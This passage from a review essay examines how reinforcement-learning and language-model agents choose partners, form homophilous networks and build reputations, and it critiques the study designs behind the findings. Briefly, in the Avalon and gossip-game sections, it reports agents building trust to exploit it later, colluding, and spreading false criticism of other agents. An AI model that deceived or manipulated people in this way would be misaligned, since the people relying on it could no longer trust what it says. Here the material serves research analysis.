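Strangers may also behave badly because they are strangers. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *Defection at First Sight*, studied this with reinforcement learning, which is trial-and-error training in which rewarded actions become more likely. Twenty agents played the Prisoner's Dilemma in pairs. Each player got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 5 and its partner got 0. After every game, either player could leave for a random new partner it knew nothing about.

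Within 100 training episodes, agents learned to defect against every new partner. Leaving after the first game only led to a defection by the next partner, so many agents learned to stay after that game whatever their partner had done. From the second game on, most eventually learned to leave defectors and stay with cooperators. Cooperation became stable after about a million episodes. In terms of the rule, the agents created their own switching cost of 2 points, because every new partnership starts with a round worth 1 point instead of 3. The poor treatment of newcomers in Friedman and Resnick's model has a similar effect.

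Such an agent observes only two values, the number of games the partnership has lasted and its partner's last action. It can't tell its partner from any other agent with the same two values, so it is loyal to a cooperative partnership that has survived the first round, whoever the partner is.

*To Promote Full Cooperation in Social Dilemmas, Agents Need to Unlearn Loyalty* (Leung, Lenaerts and Turrini, 2024) uses "loyalty" in an even less specific sense, to mean keeping every neighbour regardless of its conduct. The paper's 1,000 agents had about 30 neighbours each and learned when to cut a connection. Most came to keep cooperators and drop defectors, but before cooperation was complete, some kept every neighbour. This held back cooperation because defectors kept their partners. An agent that is loyal in this sense is reluctant to switch but does not prefer any particular partner.

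### Partner choice in reinforcement learning

In a well-known earlier experiment, Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019, *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*) trained agents to maximize their own reward in a Prisoner's Dilemma where a lone defector got 4 points instead of 5. In each round, every agent directly chose another to play with, and the chosen agent couldn't refuse. The researchers ran the simulation 14 times and compared it with a version that paired agents at random.

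Under random matching, agents soon learned to defect and never stopped. With partner choice, they also defected at first, because they had not yet learned whom to pick. From about episode 2,500, they got better at finding agents that had just cooperated and exploited them. But cooperators were now playing more games, so cooperation could become rewarding. From about episode 5,000, more agents learned tit-for-tat, which means copying the other player's last action, and exploitation earned less reward. Mutual cooperation became the most common outcome at around episode 10,000, when about 90% of chosen partners had cooperated in their previous game. By about episode 15,000, it made up the large majority of outcomes.

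Whether this is evidence of lasting preferences depends on what information the agents received. Each agent had two neural networks, one for choosing a partner and one for playing. The playing network received only the opponent's last action. Two opponents that had both just cooperated gave it the same input, so when playing, an agent could not have treated one better than the other based on its identity.

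The network that chose partners received the last action of every other agent without names, but the input had one position per agent. If agent 7 always occupied the seventh position, the network could in principle have learned to favour agent 7 whatever it had just done. The paper does not state whether the positions were fixed or how often the same two agents chose each other. Its network diagrams show that connections became more evenly spread as cooperation grew. This doesn't show whether agents favoured particular partners, because a population of exclusive pairs would also give every agent the same number of games.

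The safest reading is that agents learned to prefer whoever had cooperated most recently, so each agent's public reputation depended only on its last action. A tit-for-tat player that punished a defector was less likely to be chosen in the next round, because its own last action was now a defection. Agents that always cooperated avoided this loss and often earned the most, although they depended on tit-for-tat players to discourage defection. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023) points out that an agent could also cooperate occasionally to attract a partner and then exploit it.

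Anastassacos and colleagues also varied how often agents tried random actions. More random play moved the population through these stages faster but left it less cooperative at the end. With too little random play, agents did not reach cooperation even in twice as many episodes. A preference for good partners can therefore be slow to appear for reasons unrelated to the partners, such as a training setting that keeps agents from trying others.

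### Conventions that fail with strangers

Agents may also have reason to stay with their training partners because they have learned to coordinate in ways no outsider knows. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game of ten levers. Two players who can't communicate each choose a lever. If they choose the same one, they both receive its payoff, which is 1 point for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. If they choose different levers, they get nothing.

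Two agents that train together will settle by chance on one of the nine better levers and earn 1 point every time. If one of them then meets an agent from another pair, the two will match only one time in nine and earn 0.11 points on average. If they had chosen the tenth lever, each would have earned 0.9 points with any stranger who reasoned the same way.

Hu and colleagues' training method randomly relabels the nine equivalent levers for one of the two players, so an agreement such as "always pull lever 4" no longer works. Aiming for a 1-point lever succeeds only one time in nine, so agents learn to pull the tenth lever instead. The researchers found the same weakness in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints. Agents did well with the partners they had trained with and much worse with agents from separate training runs.

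An agent that had learned a private convention with B would have good reason to choose B over a stranger, since it would earn 1 point with B and only 0.11 with the stranger. This preference is instrumental and depends on the convention, so a copy of B, or any other agent from the same training run that followed the same convention, would do just as well. If the stranger had time to learn the convention, B's advantage should disappear too.

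Anastassacos and colleagues trained all their agents in the same population and did not test them with outsiders. Tit-for-tat is simple enough that it might carry over to strangers, but how an agent selects partners could depend on what cooperation signalled in its own population. In a group where defectors sometimes cooperate to attract victims, a single cooperative act is much weaker evidence that an agent will keep cooperating.

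### Rewarded exchanges between language-model agents

In 1958, the sociologist George Homans proposed a theory of social life centred on the idea that people repeat actions that brought them a reward. Wang, Zhang and Chen (2025) tested this idea with language-model agents in *Investigating and Extending Homans' Social Exchange Theory*. They give the example of a person who trades successfully with someone and then wants to trade with that partner again.

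Three agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet played ten rounds. Each started with five units of three resources and received 15 more units of its own resource every round. A single unit was worth 1 point, a set of two different resources 4, and a set of all three 9, so agents could gain a lot by trading. They first negotiated in public, then decided separately what to hand over, and could break their promises. Each agent kept an affinity score from 1 to 5 for each of the others and updated it after every round. The researchers repeated the experiment five times.

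They measured success by the value of the resources that changed hands. The median rose from 3.83 in the opening phase to 6.00 in the middle of the game, which they took as support for Homans's proposition. Average values also rose with two other models, from 6.83 to 7.40 with GPT-4o and from 2.04 to 3.09 with OLMo-2-13B. But the paper does not report whether an agent that had done well with one partner returned to that partner more often than to the other. A rise in total trade is equally compatible with growing loyalty and with agents trading more with everyone.

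The design gave agents little opportunity to favor one partner. Each resource had only one regular producer, so an agent needed a steady supply from both other producers to complete sets. Stocks also grew every round, which may have made larger trades easier regardless of what had happened in earlier rounds.

A more serious problem is that the agents were instructed to give priority to partners who consistently kept promises, start with small trades and build trust gradually. The instructions even described an early phase of small trades to test relationships and a middle phase of more profitable exchange. The results closely match this description, so the agents may simply have been following instructions.

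The same applies to the agents' response to broken promises. The value of later exchanges fell by 33% after a breach worth up to 5 points, by 65% after one worth 5 to 10 points, and by 97% after a larger one. With GPT-4o, the drops were only 5%, 6% and 20%. The agents had instructions to cut trade with unreliable partners and to stop dealing with them after repeated failures. The difference between the models suggests that they followed these instructions to different degrees, but the experiment didn't test agents without the instructions, so it doesn't show what they would do on their own.

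In round 10 of a further test, two agents withheld everything they had promised. The third player, a person in some trials and a language-model agent in others, kept trading with the partners that had cheated. Exchange gradually settled, though its level still fluctuated. Wang, Zhang and Chen attribute the continued trade to the players' need for one another's resources. The stay-or-switch rule also predicts it when there is nobody else to switch to.

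A direct test of Homans's example would need at least two equally reliable suppliers of each resource, offering the same goods. The experimenter would randomly choose which supplier completes the first few trades and give the agents no advice about favouring partners. If agents kept returning to the supplier that delivered first, regardless of its position in the list, reward would have produced a preference for a particular partner.

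## Choosing partners from a list of descriptions

The agents in the trading experiment had ten rounds to learn what their partners were like, but in most experiments on partner choice, the agent has never dealt with any of the candidates. It reads a list of short descriptions, which may give each candidate's age, politics, hobbies or number of existing connections, and picks one or more. The software records the new tie and moves on to the next agent, which usually has no memory of earlier choices.

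Researchers have used this design mainly to ask whether language models build social networks the way people do. People tend to form ties with others who share their traits (homophily), who already have many ties (preferential attachment), or who are partners of their existing partners (triadic closure).

### Turning choices into weights

These tendencies overlap. A candidate with many connections probably has some in common with the agent, and friends of friends are often similar to each other, so counting choices can't separate the causes. *Network Formation and Dynamics Among Multi-LLMs* (Papachristou and Yuan, 2024) uses a discrete-choice model to separate them, as economists do to infer what people value from the options they pick.

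The model gives every candidate a score of *d*ᵖ × *w*ʰ × *c*ᵗ, where *d* is the candidate's number of connections, *w* is the number of traits it shares with the agent, and *c* is the number of connections the two have in common. The exponents *p*, *h* and *t* are the weights for preferential attachment, homophily and triadic closure. The agent's chance of choosing a candidate is that candidate's score divided by the total score of everyone on the list. A weight of zero means the agent ignores that feature, and a negative weight means it is less likely to choose candidates with more of it.

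Suppose agent A chooses between B, C and D, each of which has twice as much of one feature as the other two. B shares four traits with A, while the others share two. C has 40 connections, while the others have 20. D has six connections in common with A, while the others have three. For GPT-4's choices in a network of Caltech students, Papachristou and Yuan estimated *h* at 1.95, *t* at 0.59 and *p* at 0.41, so B's extra traits multiply its score by 2 to the power of 1.95, or 3.86. In a company's communication network, the same model's *h*, *t* and *p* were −1.84, 0.94 and 0.42, so B's extra traits would lower its score.

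| Candidate | Has twice as many | Relative score (students) | Chance (students) | Relative score (company) | Chance (company) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | Shared traits | 3.86 | 58% | 0.28 | 8% |
| C | Connections | 1.33 | 20% | 1.34 | 38% |
| D | Connections in common | 1.51 | 22% | 1.92 | 54% |

(The researchers rescaled the counts before fitting the model, so applying their weights to raw counts is a simplification.)

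Researchers see only the choices, so they infer the weights from them. A program tries different weights and keeps the set that makes the observed choices most probable. For example, if two candidates were alike except that one shared twice as many traits with the chooser, and agents picked that one 3.86 times as often, the best estimate of *h* would be 1.95.

### Homophily on real network data

Papachristou and Yuan used Facebook friendship networks from three American universities, call records from Andorra and the company network. They deleted one real connection for each person they sampled. A model then chose a new connection for that person from a list that included the deleted contact. The list had 15 candidates in the Facebook networks and five in the others. The table gives the lowest and highest weights among five models, all from 2024 or earlier.

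| Network | Homophily | Preferential attachment | Triadic closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, three universities | 0.47 to 2.57 | 0.18 to 0.46 | −0.06 to 0.84 |
| Phone calls in Andorra | 0.21 to 3.92 | 0.21 to 0.54 | −0.24 to −0.04 |
| Company | −2.44 to −0.36 | 0.42 to 1.38 | −0.02 to 1.13 |

On the Facebook data, homophily had the largest weight for every model, except that it tied with triadic closure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet at Caltech. It also had the largest weight on the phone data for every model except GPT-3.5. In the company, where each person was either a manager or a subordinate, all five models preferred people in the opposite role. Papachristou and Yuan attribute this to career advancement, since agents acting for employees often chose managers.

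The claim that homophily was the strongest factor depends partly on how the statistical model measures strength. Each weight gives the effect of a proportional change, and the number of mutual friends can vary much more than the number of shared traits when a profile lists only a few traits. For GPT-4 at Caltech, a model with only homophily and one with only triadic closure explained the choices about equally well. When the model included all three factors, the weight for triadic closure fell from 1.53 to 0.59 and the weight for homophily fell from 2.78 to 1.95. Much of the apparent preference for similar people could therefore be a preference for friends of friends, or the reverse.

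In the Caltech data, GPT-4 picked the friend who had been deleted roughly 18% of the time, about 2.7 times as often as random guessing would. Real friendships evidently depend on much that isn't in the profiles.

### Lists that make one trait stand out

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *Homophily-Induced Emergence of Biased Structures in LLM-Based Multi-Agent AI Systems*, collected more than a million choices from four fairly simple models. In their main experiments, each newcomer to a network saw up to 50 existing members, picked at random, and chose three. When the list showed only how many connections each member had, the models mostly chose the best-connected members. This is more extreme than ordinary preferential attachment, in which a member with twice as many connections is twice as likely to attract a newcomer. But Mehdizadeh and Hilbert acknowledge that the models may just have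 used the only information they had. Papachristou and Yuan also got star-shaped networks when they showed only the number of connections, and more realistic ones when they showed who was connected to whom.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert then added one trait with two possible values, such as liberal or conservative. They measured homophily with a coefficient that is 0 when ties ignore the trait and 1 when every tie joins members with the same value. For politics it exceeded 0.95. With two equally large groups, a coefficient of 0.95 means that 97.5% of ties are within a group, compared with 50% under random choice. The models differed on other traits. GPT-4o Mini scored close to 1 on almost all of them, while Gemini 1.5 Flash showed little homophily by gender.

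Choices between groups were often lopsided. Male newcomers chose women much more often than female newcomers chose men, and people without a degree chose graduates more often than the reverse. Women and graduates therefore ended up with more connections.

The members had random names such as "fefg", and Mehdizadeh and Hilbert did not control for any preference models might have for some names over others. They argue that any such effect is small compared with the effect of the traits. That seems right for politics but less certain for the weaker traits. A preferred name would also attract newcomers in general, so it would make a member popular rather than create a preference particular to one agent.

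Chang, Chaszczewicz and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Generate Structurally Realistic Social Networks But Overestimate Political Homophily*, compared the political effect with data on people. They created 50 personas with the gender, age, race, religion and party affiliation of a sample of Americans. A model took on one persona at a time and chose friends from the rest. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, friendships between members of different parties were 82% rarer than random pairing would produce, or 66% rarer when the list also showed each candidate's existing friends. The corresponding figure for Twitter was 47%, which may be too high for people in general because the sample consisted of users who followed politicians. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B created no cross-party friendships.

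Party's effect could have come from its correlation with race or religion, so Chang and colleagues shuffled the traits among the personas to remove any correlation. Party still mattered most. It also appeared in 87% of the reasons the model gave for its choices, while religion, the next most common, appeared in 43%. Adding interests to the profiles did not reduce party's influence, because the model wrote the interests itself and they often revealed the persona's party. "Social justice" appeared among the interests of 62.5% of Democrats and 0.2% of Republicans.

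Although the models emphasized political party, they seemed to understate homophily by race and religion compared with real networks. Chang and colleagues suspect that the emphasis on party comes from the amount of political argument in online training data. If so, agents built on the same model will share that emphasis, and a population whose personas mention politics will form steady pairs within parties even if no agent prefers one member of its party over another.

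### What the software puts on the list

An agent can choose only from the candidates it sees, so the software that lists them also affects which ties form. In *Modeling Network Formation with LLM Agents*, Gkartzios, Pitoura and Tsaparas ran 500 agents, all using Qwen3, for three rounds. In each round, an agent saw the friends of its friends and three random strangers, and approached up to three of these candidates.

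When the lists showed age, race and sex, the share of ties between agents of the same race rose from 27% to 51%, and the share within the same age group rose from 20% to 59%. The share within the same sex fell slightly, from 50% to 45%. When the lists showed personality scores instead, similarity had a smaller effect. Each personality trait had four score ranges, and the share of ties within the same range rose from 41% to 52% for openness but only from 40% to 41% for agreeableness. The prompt included the instruction to "prefer people who fit your values and goals", which may have encouraged agents to choose similar candidates.

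In some runs, the agent that was asked could refuse, and the software then added it to the asking agent's "rejection memory". The study is unusual among list experiments because what happened between two particular agents affected what one of them could do later. But the software used the memory to remove past refusers from the list, so the agent never decided to avoid them. Allowing refusals had little effect on homophily, and the share of ties within the same race rose only from 51% to 52%. An experimenter could test whether agents hold a refusal against someone by leaving the refuser on the list, with a note of what happened, next to a stranger with the same description.

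Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, studied how advantages build up over time. Their networks contained two types of agent that answered questions or debated together. At each step, the software picked senders and receivers. A sender wrote a paragraph arguing for collaboration. The receiver saw this paragraph, the sender's role and the name of its model, then accepted or refused and decided how much communication to allow.

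When the two types of agents ran on a stronger and a weaker model from the same family, those on the stronger model generally gained more influence, measured by how much communication they sent relative to how much they received. But agents assigned to explain answers gained more influence than those assigned to verify them, even when the explainers ran on the weaker model. Debaters who argued for a position also gained more influence than those who argued against it.

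Zhang and Krishnamurthy describe this as preferential attachment, but the design produces part of it. The software selects a type more often if it has communicated more. If a type had half of the agents and 70% of past communication, the software would select it between 50% and 70% of the time, before any agent had made a decision. The software picks agents at random within a type, so this feedback benefits the type and not a particular member.

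They also prove that, under certain assumptions, an early lead does not last, because each type's share of communication settles at a single value whatever happened at the start. In Skyrms and Pemantle's model of daily visits without forgetting, by contrast, an agent's early luck could permanently influence its habits.

### Choosing a partner for a job

In *Not Birds of a Feather*, Wang and colleagues asked agents to choose a task collaborator rather than a friend, and homophily disappeared. They ran a set of 375 trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, including the 150 described earlier, in which the hosts were neutral and had no personality of their own. Neutral hosts chose the conscientious candidate out of six 68.7% of the time and never chose the agreeable one. Their choices depended heavily on the task.

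| Task | Most frequent choices of neutral hosts |
|---|---|
| Creative ideas | Open, 100% |
| Strategic planning | Conscientious, 96.7% |
| Problem solving | Conscientious, 96.7% |
| Combining information | Conscientious, 90% |
| Analytical reasoning | Conscientious, 60%; neurotic, 36.7% |

Hosts that chose the neurotic candidate for analysis nearly always said it would be vigilant and catch mistakes. Hosts neglected the agreeable candidate. In research on human teams, however, agreeableness is one of the personality traits most closely linked to performance, although the link is modest.

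In the other 225 trials, the host had one of five personalities, and one candidate always had the same personality as the host. Hosts chose that candidate 25 times (11.1%), compared with the 16.7% expected from random choice among six candidates. Wang and colleagues suggest that this could be a side effect of most hosts choosing the personality that suited the task, since few hosts had that personality themselves.

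Their figures rule this out as a full explanation. Each personality hosted 45 trials with the same mix of tasks. If every host had chosen as the neutral hosts did, conscientious hosts would have picked a partner with their own personality in 68.7% of trials, open hosts in 22%, neurotic hosts in 9.3%, and hosts with the other two personalities in none. The average across the five personalities would be 20%, which is above chance.

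| Host's personality | Expected choices of own kind, out of 45 | Actual choices |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientious | 31 | 13 |
| Open | 10 | 11 |
| Neurotic | 4 | 1 |
| Extraverted | 0 | 0 |
| Agreeable | 0 | 0 |

Conscientious hosts account for almost the whole shortfall. They usually recruited the neurotic or the open candidate, typically explaining that they were good at carrying out plans and that the candidate would supply what they lacked. The evidence that agents look for complementary partners therefore comes largely from hosts with one personality.

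This result also comes from only one model and one description of each personality. Every description included a drawback, and the agreeable candidate's was that it was "reluctant to voice disagreement". Hosts might have rejected that drawback rather than agreeableness itself. Wang and colleagues did not have the chosen partners do the work, so it is unknown whether the hosts chose well.

### Why similarity matters in some experiments and not others

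The most obvious difference is what the agents wanted a partner for. Someone looking for a friend may value a shared hobby, but a careful planner gains little from hiring a second careful planner. The reversal in Papachristou and Yuan's company network fits this explanation, although the available traits changed along with the setting. Mentioning work was not enough to cause a reversal, since agents in their artificial networks preferred similar candidates whether the prompt placed them in a school, a workplace or a community. The reversal may depend on having a specific job to fill.

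The traits differed too. Knowing someone's political views barely helps predict whether they can repair a job queue, while conscientiousness sounds like an ability even if the prompt states that it isn't one. But the type of trait can't be the whole explanation, because agents in the study by Gkartzios and colleagues did favour similar personalities when they were looking for social contacts. Those agents ran on another model and were told to look for a good fit, so the comparison is loose. A direct test would give one model the same six candidates and change only whether it was choosing a friend or a collaborator.

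Lists may also make similarity matter more. An agent that sees "liberal" in both its own profile and a candidate's can match the two words without learning anything else. In a test by Chang and colleagues, homophily increased for every trait when the profiles contained only that trait. In conversation, an agent has to discover what the other is like. Alisch and colleagues contrast choice from a labelled menu with free contact, where homophily was weak.

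### From kinds of partner to individuals

Agents' tastes for kinds of partner can be quite stable. When Papachristou and Yuan raised the randomness of GPT-4's output from low to high, the homophily weight at Caltech fell only from 1.95 to 1.72. Agents without memory can get such a taste only from the model's training and the prompt, so it will persist between sessions, and every copy with the same prompt will share it. If A has only this kind of taste, it could choose B every day for a year without preferring B to a similar candidate.

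The discrete-choice formula has no term for B itself. Its terms are connections, shared traits and friends in common, all of which another candidate could have. If A did favour B in particular, that preference would appear in the model as random variation. In the real networks, the two were indistinguishable because each sampled person made only one choice.

Researchers could add the missing term by multiplying B's score by a number *k* that reflects its past dealings with A. Suppose A repeatedly chooses between B and a stranger with an identical profile and an equally good public record. The rest of the formula then cancels out, so A's chance of choosing B is *k*/(*k* + 1). If A chooses B 75 times out of 100, *k* is 3. The researchers would also have to shuffle the list and swap the names, as in the earlier example of 100 requests, to check that the extra choices came from the shared history.

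*k* also shows how much similarity A would give up to stay with B. With a homophily weight of 1.95, a *k* of 3 roughly cancels out a stranger's 75% advantage in shared traits. If B shared four traits with A and the stranger shared seven, A would be about equally likely to choose either.

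## How reputations form and steer choice

The factor *k* reflects only A's own dealings with B, but much of what an agent knows about a possible partner may come from other agents' gossip or a public record, such as a rating. Agents that judge B by their own dealings can reach different conclusions about it, but if they all read the same record, they will tend to agree, and B becomes popular or unpopular with everyone at once.

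Game theorists distinguish between direct reciprocity, in which A helps B because B helped A, and indirect reciprocity, in which A helps B because B has helped others. Indirect reciprocity can work even if A and B never meet again.

### Private and pooled records

Suppose agents A, B and C have each asked both of the others for help ten times. The table shows how many requests succeeded, and whom each agent would ask next if it always chose the partner with the better record.

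| Agent asking | Successes with A | Successes with B | Successes with C | Choice from own record | Choice from pooled record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 9 | 6 | B | B |
| B | 5 | – | 8 | C | C |
| C | 8 | 7 | – | A | B |
| All | 13 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 14 of 20 | | |

When each agent uses only its own records, A asks B, B asks C and C asks A. If they pool them, B has the best record, at 80%, so A and C both ask B. B can't ask itself, so it asks C, and nobody asks A. A's choice of B is then no longer particular to A.

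If A's help really suits C better, pooling leads C to a worse partner. But the difference between eight successes and seven may well be luck, and then the pooled record gives C a better estimate. Pooling also makes a poor record hard to repair, since A gets no more requests and can't show that it has improved. (It could start again under a new name.)

Gossip falls between the two. If A tells C about its ten requests to B, C then knows of 16 successes in 20 requests to B. That is the same rate as A's eight in ten, so C no longer has a reason to prefer A. If the message never reaches C, or C doesn't believe it, C still prefers A.

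How well a score distinguishes between partners depends on its design. One model in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) labels every agent either good or bad. A player sees its opponent's label with a fixed probability and otherwise assumes the opponent is good. Such a player can't prefer one good opponent to another. With finer scores, agents may disagree about what a number means. The agents in *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) learn both how to rate others and how to act on the ratings, so one agent may treat 0.7 as favourable while another does not. Ten agents all connected to one another arrived at the same standard. In a network where a few agents had most of the connections, those agents came to behave differently from the rest.

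The rule for judging conduct also matters. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple rule called image scoring, which bases an agent's reputation only on its own actions. Under this rule, refusing to help always counts against the agent, even if the other agent was a known cheat. More complex rules also depend on whom the agent helped or refused. Anastassacos and colleagues' tit-for-tat players lost partners after punishing defectors, which a rule that excused justified refusals could have prevented.

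### How reputation affects who gets chosen

*The Resistance: Avalon* is a party game in which players repeatedly have to decide whom to trust. In a five-player game, three players are secretly good and two are evil. The evil players know each other, and one good player, Merlin, knows who they are. In each round, a leader proposes a team of two or three for a mission, everyone discusses the proposal, and a majority has to approve it. Any evil player on the team can then secretly make the mission fail. The evil side wins if three missions fail. The good side wins if three succeed, unless the evil side then correctly guesses who Merlin is.

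In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, Ellawela (2026) had agents running on GPT-5.1 play 188 games. In the main tournament, five agents called Alice, Bob, Charlie, Diana and Eve played 50 games in a row, with new random roles each time. After every game, the software revealed all the roles. Each agent then wrote two or three sentences about its own play and a brief observation about every other player. In later games, each agent could read its last three self-assessments and all its accumulated observations about the other players.

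The agents used these notes. A search for phrases such as "last game" and "track record" found 105 references to past games in their discussions. In game 3, for instance, Bob suggested starting with Alice and Diana because both tended to play straightforwardly early on. Still, most messages did not mention the past. Each player speaks once about every proposed team, and a game has at least three missions, so 50 games contain at least 750 messages, of which at most about one in seven contained such a reference.

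Ellawela measured reputation by counting favourable words, such as "trustworthy" and "reliable", in the notes. After 20 games, Alice had 76, Diana 63, Charlie 49, Bob 42 and Eve 29. Ellawela then compared the top two with the bottom two, leaving out Charlie. In games 21 to 50, Alice and Diana together received 150 places on approved teams, 45.6% more than the 103 that Bob and Eve received. Excluding leaders' choices of themselves, the difference was 38%.

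These figures contain a small error. Ellawela gives averages of 4.84 and 3.32 places per game, which imply 31 games, but there are only 30 games from 21 to 50. The percentage is the same either way.

A bigger problem is that the result comes from one tournament and compares two players with two others. Even if reputation had no influence, the better-regarded pair would come out ahead in about half of such tournaments. The size of the gap is more informative, but something other than remembered conduct could have caused it.

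The players kept their names throughout, so the model may have favoured the names "Alice" and "Diana". If these players already received more places in the first 20 games, they could have earned the favourable words through successful missions, and their reputations would result from being selected. Ellawela does not report places for those games. An experimenter could test this by copying the tournament as it stood after game 20 and continuing it many times, swapping the notes about Alice and Eve in half of the copies. If the extra places moved to Eve, the notes would be the cause.

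Luck with roles may also have shaped the reputations. In their notes, the agents called Bob "straightforward" 27 times when he had been good and never when he had been evil, and Alice 28 times when good and once when evil. Players are therefore described favourably partly because they draw good roles. Each player can expect 12 good roles in 20 games, but 10 or 14 would be unremarkable. The software draws roles afresh each game, so if leaders chose Alice because she had often been good, they were rewarding luck that made her no more likely to be good next time.

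Even if remembered conduct caused the whole gap, it would show only that Alice and Diana were popular. All five agents watch the same missions and learn the same roles, so their separate notes resemble a shared record. The agents did show some signs of disagreement. In game 23, for example, Eve preferred Alice and Bob to Alice and Diana because Alice and Bob had played more conservatively in the past. Counting each leader's choices would show whether such differences lasted.

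The agents warned against relying on old partners. In game 35, Bob said that "anchoring off past games can be a trap" if a trusted player had drawn an evil role this time. Eve wanted to avoid reusing "trusted" pairs and suggested Bob and Charlie instead. This advice is sensible when roles are random, but an evil player hoping to break up a good team would also give it. Ellawela concludes that avoiding such pairs became standard practice. If so, it had limited effect, since the better-regarded players still received more team places across games 21 to 50.

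Evil players also sometimes exploited trust within a single game by letting an early mission succeed and sabotaging a later one. They did this in 9 of 12 games when the model's reasoning setting was medium or high, and in 27 of 76 when it was low.

Ellawela also ran 60 games with memory and 60 without, using five to ten players, but compared only which side won. The missing control is whether Alice and Diana still received more places when nobody remembered anything. If they did, memory could not be the reason. The evil side won 40 games with memory and 48 without. Memory may have helped good players recognise evil ones, although a difference of eight games could also be chance.

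### How reputation affects which ties survive

Avalon players can leave someone off a team, but they still have to play with that person. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) presents RepuNet, a multi-agent reputation system where agents can stop dealing with each other altogether.

Suppose A and B play a round of the Prisoner's Dilemma and B defects. The language model running A reads what happened, along with A's previous judgement of B, and writes a new judgement. It might write that B puts its own interests first, and give B a score between −1 and 1. A also updates a judgement of its own standing with others. A then decides whether to keep its tie to B, which marks B as an agent it is willing to play with again. Ties run in one direction, so B can keep its tie to A even if A drops B.

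Next, A decides whether it is satisfied or dissatisfied enough to gossip and, if so, picks a listener, C. C summarises the message and rates its credibility on a five-point scale, considering A's reputation and how much past gossip C has found unbelievable. C then revises its own judgement of B and, if it already has a tie to B, decides whether to cut that tie. C can't form a new tie to B through gossip, because new ties require a meeting.

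The agents make all these decisions by answering prompts, without a fixed formula. Each agent stores its own judgement of every other agent it knows about, so A and C can disagree about B for as long as their experiences differ. A single public rating would not allow this.

Ren and colleagues tested RepuNet with 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini. The agents played the Prisoner's Dilemma, decided whether to join a voluntary energy-saving programme, and chose whether to share returns as promised in an investment game. The table gives average cooperation over the last five rounds of five runs.

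| Version | Prisoner's Dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| No gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip, but no stored reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

The stored reputations made a very large difference. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, full RepuNet also raised cooperation to 95% with two other models, from 10% for one and 25% for the other. It is less clear whether choosing good partners helped. RepuNet also prompts agents to consider how others see them, which might make them cooperate with anybody. The version without stored reputations removed agents' judgements of both themselves and others, so the two effects can't be separated. An experiment that kept the records but assigned partners at random would separate them.

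Ren and colleagues also report that well-regarded agents formed dense clusters and cut off those with bad reputations. They illustrate this with network diagrams from one of the five runs in each scenario, but don't compare the clustering with what would be expected by chance. The agents' personas could have contributed to the clustering, since half described the agent as self-interested and half as altruistic or community-minded. But the clusters were probably not just groups of altruists. Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma reached 93%, so if everyone played equally often, the self-interested half must have cooperated at least 86% of the time.

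Because nearly all the agents cooperated, they had little reason to prefer one partner to another. An agent that keeps ties to 15 well-behaved agents and drops the other four is avoiding bad partners, but it has no favourite. To find favourites, researchers would have to count how often the same cooperators return to each other and compare this with the baseline that randomly swaps partners.

### What gossip adds

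Removing gossip from RepuNet lowered cooperation by only two to four percentage points, which is about the size of the error margins. The agents' own experience accounted for most of the effect on cooperation. One reason may be that gossip in RepuNet can break a tie but can't create one. About 90% of the gossip in the energy-saving scenario was positive, so little of it could break ties.

Ren and colleagues see the mostly positive gossip as a difference between language models and people. But 85% of agents took part in the programme by the end, so there was more good conduct than bad to talk about.

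Gossip can matter much more when agents have no other information to use. Several groups, including Horibe, Itao and Toyokawa in *Emergence of reputation-based cooperation in LLM agents* (2026), have studied reputation as a source of cooperation among language-model agents. Zhu and colleagues designed a game in which no pair meets twice, so nobody can repay a favour directly. In each round, one member of a pair can give up an amount, *c*, to provide the other with a larger amount, *b*. Agents alternate between the roles of donor and recipient. After each decision, the recipient sends the whole group a message about the donor in one of five tones, ranging from praise to harsh criticism.

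Suppose everyone helps agents with a clean record and refuses known defectors. An agent that gives loses *c* now but receives *b* in the next round. If it values next-round rewards at a fraction *γ* of immediate ones, the two rounds together are worth *γb* − *c*. An agent that refuses avoids losing *c* but gets no more help, so its future rewards are zero. Giving is worthwhile, then, when *γ* is at least *c*/*b*. For example, if *c* is 1 and *b* is 5, *γ* has to be at least 0.2. Zhu and colleagues used 0.99. But if everyone defects regardless of gossip, no single agent gains by helping, so the agents could also have ended up all defecting.

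Most did not. Agents received instructions to maximise their own long-term reward, and the table shows how often they helped.

| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
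| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

The results for the last three models varied widely across the five runs. When the game had a known last round, helping was no longer worthwhile in theory. A donor in that round has nothing to gain from a good reputation, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier round. Reasoning models mostly refused to help in this version, while some chat models kept helping.

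Reasoning models' gossip mainly criticised defectors, while chat models' gossip was mostly neutral. This may be another reason negative gossip was scarce in RepuNet, which ran on GPT-4o mini, a chat model.

Zhu and colleagues then added an agent that always defected and never gossiped. The other agents helped it less and less as its refusals accumulated. In a harder test, two agents always defected, praised each other and spread false criticism of everyone else. With most models, the regular agents still earned more than the two defectors, because they compared the messages with their own experience and stopped believing the false ones.

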